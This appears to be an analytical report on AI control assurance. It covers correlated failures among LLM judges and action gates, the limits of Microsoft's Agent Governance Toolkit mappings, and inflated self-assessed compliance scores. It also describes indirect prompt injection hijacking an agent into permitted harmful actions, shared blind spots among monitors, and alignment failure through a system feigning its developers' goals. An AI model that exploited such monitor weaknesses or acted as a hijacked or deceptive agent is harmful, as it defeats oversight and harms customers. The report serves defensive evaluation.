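*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had judges decide whether one statement follows from another, and *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labelling for online shops.

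| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from three companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also reports correlated errors in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between models from three companies on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3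 between human forecasters.

Part of this may come from the tests. Kohli's answer key is the majority view of 100 people, and the sample includes, by design, items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. A mistake in any answer key would also look like an error that all the accurate models share. A panel that votes also differs from a set of controls that must all fail before harm occurs. Still, the direction of the results is consistent across quite different tasks, and I know of no reason to expect fraud screening to be an exception.

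The measurements also suggest what to change. A new prompt for the same model adds little. A model from a new family helps more, because the error correlation in *SynthAVE* is 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Among leading models, however, Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between companies as within one. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, though the mixed panel was still less accurate than a majority vote of the three leading models in the table.

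### Checks on an agent's actions

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence about controls. Yang tested gates that allow or block an agent's proposed actions, using 560 actions that the gates should have blocked. One gate applied 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
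|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Fitting the beta-factor model to the two judges gives a β of about 0.46, more than twice the value in the refund example. Using judges from different companies helped only a little. The rules alone performed slightly worse than the judge alone, but adding them to the judge worked much better than adding a second judge, probably because the rules work in a different way.

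Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud systems. With the pack, the rules on their own missed 11.1% of actions, down from 13.9%, counting referrals to a human as misses. An auditor looking at the rules alone would have recorded an improvement, but when Yang combined the rules with three judges, the pack made no difference to what got through, because the judges already caught the additional cases.

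The rules weren't a general solution. On one group of 87 actions, mostly outside the area they were written for, they missed 53%. No attacker adapted to the gates during the test. All the judges used the same prompt template, which may explain some of their shared errors.

### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

The same question arises for alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in the system's abilities or the system pretending to share its developers' goals.

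Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models now: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable in the same five of the seven conditions, so a developer who uses all of them still has those five gaps. Debate and representation engineering are a much better combination. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers alter the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find both vulnerable in only one condition, when a system applies what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

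Dung and Mai based these ratings on argument rather than experiment, and call them exploratory. Knowing that techniques share a weakness doesn't tell us how likely they are to fail together. Nobody has shown that debate and representation engineering work together in a leading model, either. The analysis is best used as a list of dependencies to test.

### The case for overlap

Engineers often use several controls against the same harm so that one can fail without disaster. This is called layered defence, or defence in depth. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. On the defence-in-depth view, the retailer is right to have five requirements about wrongful refunds, since such refunds are how it would lose most of its money.

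This is a good reason to build overlapping controls, and even correlated ones can help. Yang's two judges together missed half as much as either did alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that a stack of six safeguards failed in 57% of tests, while its best single member failed in 65%. They had calculated from separate tests of each layer that the stack would fail in 47%, so it achieved less than half of the expected improvement over its best member.

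The percentage of requirements satisfied doesn't show how much protection a second layer of controls adds, because that layer counts the same whether it catches everything the first one misses or nothing at all.

### What would show independence

Using controls with different designs is a reasonable first step towards independence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), about the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, describes how detectors are protected if their cooling fails. Flow, pressure or temperature readings can reveal the failure, and a dedicated safety system can then cut the electrical power. The paper treats this diversity as support for independence but not as proof. The retailer's filter, refund cap and human approver also differ in design, but if all three rely on the same order record, one false record can defeat them all. A reviewer should therefore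 ask for a list of what the controls share, including models, prompts, data, logins and suppliers.

Test results are better evidence if the tester puts the same cases through every control and records which cases each one missed. Separate pass rates can't show whether the misses coincide. The test also has to be large enough to reveal joint failures. For the three refund controls, 1,000 fraudulent requests should produce about one joint failure if the controls are independent and about 21 if β is 0.2. With only 50 requests, the correlated controls would have a 35% chance of producing no joint failure.

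Finding no correlation doesn't establish independence. Yang set limits in advance for how close to independent the rules and judges had to be, and the data were too imprecise to show that they met the stricter one. All the pairs of rules and judges met the looser limit, but so did a pair of judges with clearly correlated errors, so Yang rejected that limit as a test of independence. Miss rates also depended on the definition of a miss. For one judge that often referred actions to a human, the rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't.

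Where attackers are a concern, testers also have to attack the assembled system, because an adaptive attacker will look for whatever the controls have in common. The result applies only to the versions tested. During Yang's data collection, 50 of one judge's 112 batches were answered by a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the change showed only in the record of which model had replied.

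## One control claimed against many requirements

The refund agent's message filter, refund cap and approval step are three separate controls, even if they share a weakness. A company can also claim a single control, called a *blanket control*, against many requirements on a list, often with the same evidence each time. Coverage needs only one satisfied mark per requirement, so one blanket control can bring a mapping to 100% coverage.

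### Ticks in a grid

A mapping is easier to check as a grid, with a row for each requirement, a column for each control, and a tick wherever the company claims the control satisfies the requirement. Suppose the retailer keeps a log of everything the agent does and claims that this log satisfies six requirements.

| Requirement | Activity log | Approval step | Access limit | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
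| Hold refunds until a person approves them | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Show the agent only the current customer's order | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Hide card numbers | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Record every tool call | ✓ | | | |
| Vet the payment provider's tool | ✓ | | | |
| Be able to stop the agent quickly | ✓ | | | |

Every row has a tick, so coverage is 6/6, or 100%. The retailer still hasn't vetted the payment tool and can't stop the agent quickly. It justifies ticking those rows by arguing that staff who read the log might notice a tampered tool or a misbehaving agent. If it deleted the other three columns, coverage would stay at 100%.

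Two measures show how far a mapping leans on one control:

- *Reach* is the number of requirements for which the control has a tick.
- *Removal loss* is the number of requirements left without any tick once somebody deletes that control's column.

The log has a reach of 6 and a removal loss of 3, so coverage would fall to 50% without it. The approval step has a reach of 1 and a removal loss of 0, so the retailer could switch it off and still report 100%, even though it is the only control in the grid that stops a wrongful refund before the money leaves. Claiming the log against every requirement fills the rows that would otherwise be empty and makes the useful controls look dispensable.

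If the retailer ticks the log only for recording tool calls, the grid becomes much more informative, although coverage drops to 4/6, or 67%. Deleting any one column then leaves exactly one more requirement unmet.

A supplier can reduce removal loss to zero by adding a second weak control to every row, so a low figure is reassuring only if the remaining ticks are justified. Removal loss also measures the ticks the mapping would lose, which may be quite different from the protection the system would lose.

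### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that checks an AI agent's actions against written rules before the actions run. It is a good example because Microsoft has publicly mapped it to OWASP's agentic risks more than once and listed the evidence.

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced "the first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks" and named controls for each. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Top 10*, a mapping dated March 2026, marks all ten risks "Covered". A later mapping, Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, lists 11 risks and rates eight "Full" and three "Partial". It includes a risk that isn't in OWASP's published ten, agent untraceability, where an agent's actions leave no usable record. Microsoft rates this risk "Full", which raises the share of full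 ratings from 70% to 73%.

The three partial ratings differ from the earlier claims in substance as well as in strictness.

| Risk | March mapping: "Covered" | April announcement | Later mapping: "Partial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A standard inventory of models, data and software | Signed plug-ins | A fixed list of permitted tools; no software inventory or scan for vulnerable components |
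| Memory and context poisoning | Access rules for memory; several models check claims | Majority vote among models | A tamper-evident log; no isolated memory store |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Approval workflows, with several approvers for critical actions | Approval workflows with several approvers | An audit log; no approval workflows |

The last row matters most to a company like the retailer. In the March mapping, Microsoft names a source file that implements the approval workflow. In the later one, Microsoft says the toolkit has no built-in approval workflows and suggests adding them. The file named in March is in a folder of extensions, so the person who wrote the later page may not have considered it built in. Neither mapping settles the matter, so a buyer would have to install the toolkit and attempt a large refund to see whether the refund waits for human approval.

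The evidence behind the March tick for supply chains is weak. The only file Microsoft cites for it is a specification of what the inventory should contain. That can be a useful step, but it doesn't show that the software produces the inventory.

However, the later mapping may understate what the toolkit does. For memory poisoning, it recommends adding a component that fingerprints the agent's memory to detect changes. Yet Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026), which compares the toolkit with 25 requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework, already cites a "memory guard" against poisoning. Microsoft's *Reference Implementation*, a draft that the project closed without merging, describes that guard as fingerprinting stored content and rescanning it later. The ratings seem to depend partly on which parts of a large product the writer had in mind.

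The pages have also changed since publication. An older copy of *OWASP Agentic Top 10* reads "10 of 10 risks covered" and says the inventory specification achieved full coverage by closing the supply-chain gap. It also says the toolkit intercepts actions at the "kernel level", a deeper part of a system that is harder to bypass. In the current version, Microsoft still ticks all ten categories, but it reports "mappings in place" for them and advises users to add other defences. It now describes the toolkit as intercepting actions in the application layer.

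Microsoft's *Compliance*, an index of the toolkit's mappings, now lists the 11-risk version as canonical. The older page is still online, though the site menu on Microsoft's *Changelog* omits it, and the changelog is a placeholder. Anyone who reaches the older page through a search engine will find ten ticks and no notice that a later page rates three of the same risks as partial.

### One file behind ten of eleven risks

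Microsoft cites evidence under each risk in the later mapping, and nearly all of it is source files. Grouping the citations by file gives each file's reach and removal loss.

| Evidence cited | Reach (of 11 risks) | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static reviewer | 10 | 2 |
| Governance middleware, which filters messages and limits call rates | 3 | 0 |
| Tamper-evident log | 2 | 1 |
| Wrapper that restricts tools | 1 | 0 |
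| Identity check between agents | 1 | 0 |
| Behaviour monitor | 1 | 0 |
| Format of the policy file | 1 | 0 |

The static reviewer reads an agent's source code without running it and flags missing protections, such as an audit log. Microsoft cites it for every risk except memory poisoning. It is the only evidence Microsoft cites for unexpected code execution and human-agent trust exploitation.

Microsoft rates unexpected code execution "Full". The reviewer checks for one Python hazard: loading stored objects without verifying that nobody has altered them, which can let an attacker run code. The mapping also mentions rules against two Python functions that execute text as code. These checks are worthwhile, but they recognise only a few dangerous patterns in code that developers wrote, and an agent may also run commands through a tool its developers deliberately gave it. The March mapping cited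 better protections against this risk, restricted execution levels and sandboxes. The product probably still has them, since Microsoft cites execution levels and isolated containers in the April assessment. The removal test therefore shows only that this row is poorly evidenced.

For the other rows, the reviewer has the same effect as the retailer's log. The identity check between agents, for example, has a removal loss of zero. If Microsoft deleted the check, the row would still cite the reviewer's rule on the subject as evidence, even though that rule exists to report that an identity check is missing.

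In the closed draft, Microsoft was more cautious about the reviewer. It said the tool only partly covers the one risk it was matched to, the failure of a human check, because software can't give people the authority to approve or refuse. It also said detection tools are most valuable when made to act in the execution path "rather than left as reports someone may ignore".

Most of the later mapping would still hold without the reviewer, because seven of the eight "Full" rows also cite something that acts while the agent is running. The reviewer also contains ten separate rules, only one of which serves two risks. If the grid had a column for each rule, the reviewer's largest reach would be 2 risks instead of 10.

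Either a rule or the whole reviewer can be the right unit, depending on what could fail. A mistake in one rule affects one or two rows, but a team that never runs the reviewer loses all ten rules at once, which is a common-cause failure. Each column should therefore represent whatever someone could switch off, bypass or misconfigure in one step.

The same measures look quite different in Microsoft's other two mappings.

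| Mapping | Requirements or risks | Most-used item | Reach | Removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, March, by software package | 10 | Agent OS package | 4 | 4 |
| OWASP, later, by file | 11 | Static reviewer | 10 | 2 |
| Agentic Trust Framework, by file | 25 | Agent identity file | 5 | 0 |

The March mapping spreads its claims over four packages with little duplication. Its most-used package supports only four risks, but all four would lose their support if that package were removed. The Agentic Trust Framework assessment lists several pieces of evidence for most requirements, but some of them can't replace the others. If the agent identity file disappeared, the assessment would still cite .NET and Rust versions for the unique identifier requirement, which don't help a company that runs the Python version.

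That assessment also shows why a recount is worthwhile. The headline reports 18 requirements fully met and seven partially met, but the individual entries add up to 19 and six. The seventh item in its list of gaps is a weakness in the .NET package that doesn't correspond to any requirement. In this case, the error makes the coverage look slightly worse than it is.

### The function that always returned true

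In the lessons at the end of the later mapping, Microsoft reports that two separate incidents traced back to placeholder functions in trust verification. Programmers often write a placeholder, or stub, so that they can run a program before every part is finished. A function called "verify" should return true for a genuine agent and false for an impostor, but these stubs always returned true.

An identity check that always returns true would satisfy many reviewers, because the file exists, the program calls the function, and the logs show successful verifications. Testing it with genuine agents would not reveal the flaw, since a working function also returns true for them. Someone has to present a false identity and see whether the function rejects it.

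Microsoft gives no details of the incidents' consequences, but it responded sensibly: the static reviewer now flags such stubs as critical. The reviewer is well suited to finding controls that exist in name only.

If the retailer's refund limits, data access and log all relied on such a function, one fault in it would undermine all three. Each row could still cite a different file, so the grid would appear to show separate controls.

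Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a similar dependence. If a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load policies, the toolkit allows every action by default, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". In the later OWASP mapping, the policy file specifies the blocked message patterns, the personal data to redact and the permitted tools, so failing to load it could disable runtime protections for at least three risks. A grid sorted by source file doesn't show this dependence unless the policy file has its own column.

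### What Microsoft discloses

To its credit, Microsoft provides much of the evidence against its own ticks. Both the later OWASP mapping and the Agentic Trust Framework assessment open with a disclaimer that they are internal self-assessments and "NOT a validated certification or third-party audit". Microsoft added the disclaimer to the OWASP mapping after publishing it, but changed none of the ratings. In its index, Microsoft asks readers to report any control whose implementation doesn't match the claim.

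The limitations page is more useful than the disclaimers because it describes specific failures. Microsoft explains that the toolkit doesn't detect indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker corrupts an agent's reasoning by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. The toolkit also evaluates each action separately, so an agent that policy allows to read a database and post messages could copy a customer list into a public channel without breaking a rule.

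These limits seem to conflict with the first row of the March mapping, where Microsoft defines agent goal hijack partly as manipulation by indirect prompt injection and marks it "Covered". The two statements are compatible if "covered" means that the toolkit can block a forbidden action after an attacker has hijacked the agent. But that gives little protection when the harmful action is one the agent is allowed to take. The refund agent is allowed to issue refunds, so if hijacked, it could send one to a fraudster without breaking its rules.

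Microsoft recommends combining the toolkit with filters on the model's inputs and outputs, checks in the application, and isolation of the underlying computers and networks. It also cautioned in its April announcement that "no security layer is a silver bullet". Reading all of this gives buyers a fair picture of the toolkit, which they won't get from a table of ten ticks in a sales presentation alone.

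### One claim across several standards

A crosswalk matches requirements in one standard to requirements in others, so a company that claims a control satisfies one requirement can tick all the matching ones too. This saves a lot of work when the claim is sound, but a mistaken claim reused across five standards produces five mistaken ticks, which can look like agreement between five independent reviews.

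*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that automates this. The platform collects evidence from a company's software services and links each result to every relevant requirement, so one result can update coverage of several standards at once. The paper demonstrates it with a single evidence run covering eight services in a financial company's workspace, and reports governance coverage across five frameworks: SOC 2 and ISO 27001 (information security), ISO 42001 (AI management), the EU AI Act, and HIPAA (US health privacy).

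The results table links the eight services to 14 clauses, with one SOC 2 clause counted twice because two services address it. Only two services passed, both for SOC 2 alone, so the other four frameworks had no passing result. Bandara and colleagues use "coverage" as testers do, and they report the failures plainly, including four critical ones. But a buyer could easily read a headline about five frameworks as a compliance claim.

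A shared result may also fail to measure what one of the standards requires. The platform examined 2,847 records of AI activity and found personal data, including 43 email addresses and 112 full names. Bandara and colleagues treat this as a breach of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which concerns human oversight. Personal data in logs is a privacy problem, but it reveals little about whether a person can understand or stop the system. If the logs had contained no personal data, linking this check to Article 14 could have helped an oversight requirement pass without evidence that anyone could intervene.

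Vendors also reuse the description of a control. Speakeasy's *SOC 2 for agentic AI* maps the company's product to 14 SOC 2 criteria and discloses that the column describing the product's capabilities "carries the same copy as the ISO 27001 mapping". The same features may well be relevant to both standards, but identical text can't show where the standards' requirements differ.

In its later OWASP mapping, Microsoft rates the toolkit "Full" on identity and privilege abuse, partly because it redacts personal data. But in its Agentic Trust Framework assessment, Microsoft rates the toolkit's protection of personal data as only partial, because the toolkit recognises such data by fixed patterns and may miss more complex cases. Redaction also addresses only part of the OWASP risk. It limits what an over-privileged agent can reveal, but it wouldn't stop the refund agent from using a payment permission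 it should never have had. Anyone who carried the "Full" rating from one standard to the other would miss both limitations.

A crosswalk can reduce this danger by recording which requirements have no match. For instance, Bregkou's crosswalk from the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix to AIUC-1 identifies the objectives with no counterpart, so a company certified under AIUC-1 can see which objectives still need separate evidence.

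### When one control can honestly satisfy many requirements

Much reuse is legitimate, and a rule against it would waste effort. SP 800-53 expects organisations to share controls between systems. Several systems can inherit a *common control*, such as the guards and locks at a data centre. A *hybrid control* is partly inherited and partly the responsibility of the individual system. If the retailer rents computers from a cloud provider, it inherits the locks. It may also inherit the machinery for two-step login, but it must still switch this on for its own staff.

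The retailer can't practically inspect the provider's doors, so it relies on somebody who has. Microsoft hires an independent accounting firm to examine whether the controls for its Azure cloud services worked effectively over a period of time. The resulting SOC 2 Type 2 report also addresses requirements in the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue for cloud services and in another catalogue called C5. Repeating the same inspection for each catalogue would cost more and reveal little.

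A control claimed against many requirements deserves a closer look, but the number of claims alone doesn't show that the count is inflated. The reuse is legitimate if each claim has its own reason and its own test. The reason explains how the control prevents, detects or limits the harm that the requirement addresses. The control must be able to fail the test for one requirement even if it passes the tests for others.

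In its later mapping, Microsoft cites its tamper-evident log for both untraceability and memory poisoning. Each log entry stores a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Microsoft also cites the reviewer's check for missing logs under human-agent trust exploitation.

| Claim | Reason | A test that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The log makes actions traceable | Staff can reconstruct actions and detect edited records | Alter an old entry and see whether the software notices |
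| The log protects memory from poisoning | It can reveal later changes to stored data | Get the agent to save a false instruction in the normal way and see whether anything flags it |
| A check for missing logs protects people from trusting the agent too much | Staff can look back at what the agent really did | Send approvers misleading requests and count how many they approve |

The first claim made for the log is well supported. Microsoft's "Partial" is right for the second, because when an attacker persuades the agent to save a false instruction, the log accurately records the new entry and the chain stays unbroken. The third claim is weaker still. A log may help investigators afterwards, but the harm occurs when a person approves the wrong action, and checking for missing logs doesn't prevent that approval.

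One test can sometimes cover several requirements. If three standards require two-step login for the same staff accounts, one attempt to log in without the second step can test all three. If one standard also covers suppliers' accounts, the tester has to try those too. A company with hundreds of rows can group those that require the same thing, using relationships such as NIST's "equal" and "subset of", and write the reason and the test once for each group. For an inherited control, the tester also has to confirm that the provider's report covers the service the company uses and the period in which it uses it.

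## Why self-assessed coverage runs high

Lenient definitions, a trimmed list of requirements and blanket controls can raise a coverage percentage even when every answer is true under the rules a company has chosen. Some answers are also wrong. Mistakes in a self-assessment tend to raise coverage because the people answering usually gain from saying yes and seldom have to prove it.

### How wrong answers get in

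Suppose a payment company sends the retailer a questionnaire about its refund agent and will offer better terms if the answers look good. Answering no brings follow-up questions and may delay the deal, while wrongly answering yes has no consequences unless somebody checks. Even an honest manager can end up answering yes too often, because people who hope for a yes tend to stop looking once they have found a reason to give one.

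Ambiguous wording makes such a reason easier to find. "Does a person review large refunds?" could mean review before the money is sent or review of a monthly sample afterwards. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that one online compliance tool had a yes/no question with a confusing double negative. Another tool classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification", with no question about whether the police would use it, which matters under the Act. That second error makes a system look worse than it is, so unclear questions can mislead in either direction, but a company that wants to answer yes is unlikely to choose a reading that prevents it.

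Companies also count planned work as done. The retailer might adopt a policy in March that staff will test the agent's stop switch every quarter, and mark the testing requirement as satisfied because the policy exists, even though nobody has built the switch yet.

Other wrong answers are honest mistakes. The manager may know that refunds go through an approval queue but not that an engineer, while fixing a fault, gave the agent a second route to the payment provider. Answers also go out of date when somebody changes a setting or the supplier updates the model. Outdated answers are more likely to overstate coverage than understate it, because the retailer has a good reason to change a no to a yes after fixing a gap but little reason to recheck an old yes.

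### How much the wrong answers add

Let *s* be the share of requirements that the company truly meets, and *f* the share of its unmet requirements that it wrongly marks as met. If it marks all the truly met ones correctly, then

reported coverage = s + (1 − s)f

A company that meets 12 of its 20 requirements has an s of 60%. If it wrongly marks four of the eight unmet requirements as met, f is 50% and it reports 16 out of 20, or 80%. A quarter of the requirements it claims to meet are actually unmet.

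With f at 50%, companies of different quality would report the following.

| Truly met | Reported | Share of claimed items that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 54% |
| 60% | 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

The weakest company's score rises the most because it has the most unmet requirements to wrongly report as met. The best and worst companies are 60 points apart, but their reported scores differ by only 30. If weaker companies also answer more generously, the order can reverse. A company that meets 70% of the requirements with f at 20% reports 76%, while one that meets 40% with f at 80% reports 88%.

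Careful staff sometimes make the opposite mistake and mark a requirement as unmet because they can't find the evidence. If *g* is the share of truly met requirements that they miss, reported coverage becomes s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f. With s at 60%, f at 50% and g at 10%, the company reports 74%, which is still too high. With s at 95% and the same error rates, it reports 88%, which is too low. A very good company with cautious staff may therefore report less coverage than it has.

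Readers cannot work out any of these rates from the percentage alone. A company that reports 80% could meet 80% of the requirements and answer perfectly, or meet 60% and wrongly claim half of the rest. To tell which, somebody has to check at least a sample of the claimed items.

### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP's contracts with the US Army and Air Force required it to implement SP 800-171, a NIST catalogue of 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information. Contractors post a summary score to a Defense Department database. Scores range from −203 to 110, with larger deductions for more serious gaps.

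In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), MORSECORP accepted responsibility for the following sequence of scores.

| Date | Who produced the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP | 104 |
| July 2022 | A consultant it had hired | −142 |
| June 2023 | A third party | 57 |
| October 2023 | A third party | 82 |
| May 2024 | A third party | 110 |

The consultant reported that MORSECORP had fully implemented about 22% of the controls, but the company left its score of 104 in the database for almost 11 more months. It posted a new score three months after the government subpoenaed it about its security, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* calls the 2025 settlement the first of its kind to rest on a defence contractor's failure to reassess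 and promptly update its score.

The figures give a rough value for f. Each unmet requirement lowers the score by at least one point, so a score of 104 means at most six were unmet, and MORSECORP was in effect claiming to meet about 95% of the list. If it truly met 22%, then f was about 93%, and roughly three-quarters of its claims to meet a requirement were false. This assumes that its security was much the same in January 2021 as when the consultant examined it 18 months later. It also counts partial implementation as unmet, which makes f higher than a more generous rule would.

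MORSECORP admitted the scores and the dates. The government also alleged that MORSECORP knew it hadn't complied when it claimed payment, and the company paid $4.6 million to settle. The admitted facts don't show how the company arrived at 104, so the figure could reflect deceit, carelessness, or a poor understanding of the requirements.

The case concerned conventional security, such as email hosting and written security plans, not AI. The same mechanism applies to an AI supplier that scores itself, uses the score to win business and sells to customers who rarely check. Two of the sources of error are probably worse for AI. The requirements are newer, so people have had less time to agree on what they mean, and a system's behaviour can change whenever its supplier updates the model.

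Legal penalties didn't prevent the inflated score. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* explains that a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government payment may owe three times the government's damages. It also notes that the Justice Department accused Georgia Tech in 2024 of submitting false scores against the same standard. Prosecutors and whistleblowers presumably pursue the worst cases, so an f of 93% shouldn't be used as an estimate for the typical supplier. This report has no comparable measurement for AI questionnaires.

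### Self-assessment in STAR for AI

For the self-assessments in the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, companies answer the questionnaire for its AI Controls Matrix. These self-assessments form Level 1 of a programme called STAR for AI. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that Level 1 involves no third-party audit. Its *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025), an entry for an insurance-software product, describes the questionnaire as a set of yes/no questions.

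When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) introduced an automated check for its older cloud questionnaire, it acknowledged that self-assessments "vary widely" in the quality of their answers and that customers have to interpret them. A language model now grades each answer, and a company that passes receives a badge. The company sees the detailed scores privately and can revise its answers and try again, up to ten times for non-members and without limit for members. The Alliance has since extended the badge to the AI questionnaire.

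Automated grading can catch a vague or incomplete answer, and resubmission lets an honest company fix it. But the Alliance also presents the badge as assurance that a company has achieved "a robust security baseline", which a model can't establish by reading only the questionnaire. If the retailer describes its approval queue in convincing detail, the grader can't detect the engineer's second route to the payment provider. Repeated attempts may improve the description without changing the system.

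Level 2 brings in outside assessors, though buyers should check what those assessors examined. At the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) planned to award one form of Level 2 to companies that combined an ISO 42001 certificate with an automatically scored self-assessment. The Alliance explains that the certificate shows the management system exists. Under that plan, an outsider would have certified the management system, while the company would still have reported on the individual controls itself. The Alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment.

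### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also relies heavily on companies judging themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 43, providers of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III assess their own conformity without an outside body. In this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. The main exception is biometric systems, some of which need an outside assessor.

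This procedure demands much more than a page of yes/no answers, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. But the provider still decides whether the documentation is good enough before selling the system. The retailer's refund agent would probably not have to go through this procedure, because an ordinary customer-service chatbot mainly has to meet transparency duties.

Tao and colleagues write that most of the Act's remaining obligations apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A provider therefore needs to check the timetable in force before relying on the August date.

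Many companies turn to free online checkers to find out what the Act requires of them. Tao and colleagues studied 12 of them, selected from an initial 45. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots and two analysed technical material such as test results or model documentation. One of the questionnaires had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

None of the 12 had a visible check on whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. None of the eight questionnaires covered Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a company could complete any of them without being asked whether its system resists attack.

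The questionnaire with the double negative also issued a compliance score, so a user who misread the question could receive a precise-looking number based on the wrong answer. Tao and colleagues point out that a score built from a user's own answers doesn't necessarily mean the system has passed any test.

The chatbots covered more articles, but their answers were less stable. One classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The objection helped because the first answer was wrong, but a user who dislikes a correct answer can object in the same way. Tao and colleagues warn that users may omit facts, pick convenient descriptions or keep arguing until they get the result they want.

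Several of these tools aim only to identify a system's risk category, which they can do without assessing cybersecurity. Two researchers rated the tools and settled their differences by discussion. They didn't report how often they had initially agreed, or try to establish the correct legal answer for every case. They sensibly advise companies to use the tools for a first orientation and not as evidence of compliance, since the tools may otherwise encourage "a false sense of compliance".

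### When an outsider signs

Having an outsider sign the report should help, as long as the outsider examines the evidence and reaches an independent conclusion. Whether that happened is the central question in a dispute over Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits, including SOC 2.

In March 2026, an anonymous author who claims to work for a former client of Delve published a long attack on the company. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company wrote auditors' conclusions for them and that audit firms approved the reports without genuine checks. It also alleges that the company's platform produced a complete public page of security measures before the client had done any work, including data-recovery exercises that the client never carried out.

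The newsletter Analytics Drift reports an allegation about Delve that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were 99.8% identical. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a more serious allegation, that conclusions existed before the audit period had ended. If that is true, those conclusions couldn't have been based on evidence from the whole period.

Delve denies faking reports or evidence. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it issues no audit reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and write the final opinions. It attributes similar wording to standard sets of controls, and describes its pre-filled policies and board minutes as templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, who runs Delve, blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign,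 but also conceded that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to" as it grew. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping automation that touched audit workflows, and offering customers free repeat audits.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which a Delve founder described as parting ways. Neither the removal nor the offer of new audits proves fraud. In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still called the claims allegations.

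The identical text can't show on its own that nobody did the tests. Reports that follow the same standard and template will share most of their words, and 99.8% similarity could be innocent if the remaining 0.2% held everything specific to each client. But that seems very little text to describe a company's systems and the results of testing them, so the figure would justify reading the reports closely.

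Both sides agree that Delve supplied ready-made documents, but they disagree about what customers were supposed to do with them. DeepDelver admits that the author's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. If so, the customer turned a template into a false statement, whatever Delve intended. An auditor who checked only that a policy existed would have accepted that false statement. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient when the company they examine chooses and pays them, and researchers have tested this effect in experiments.

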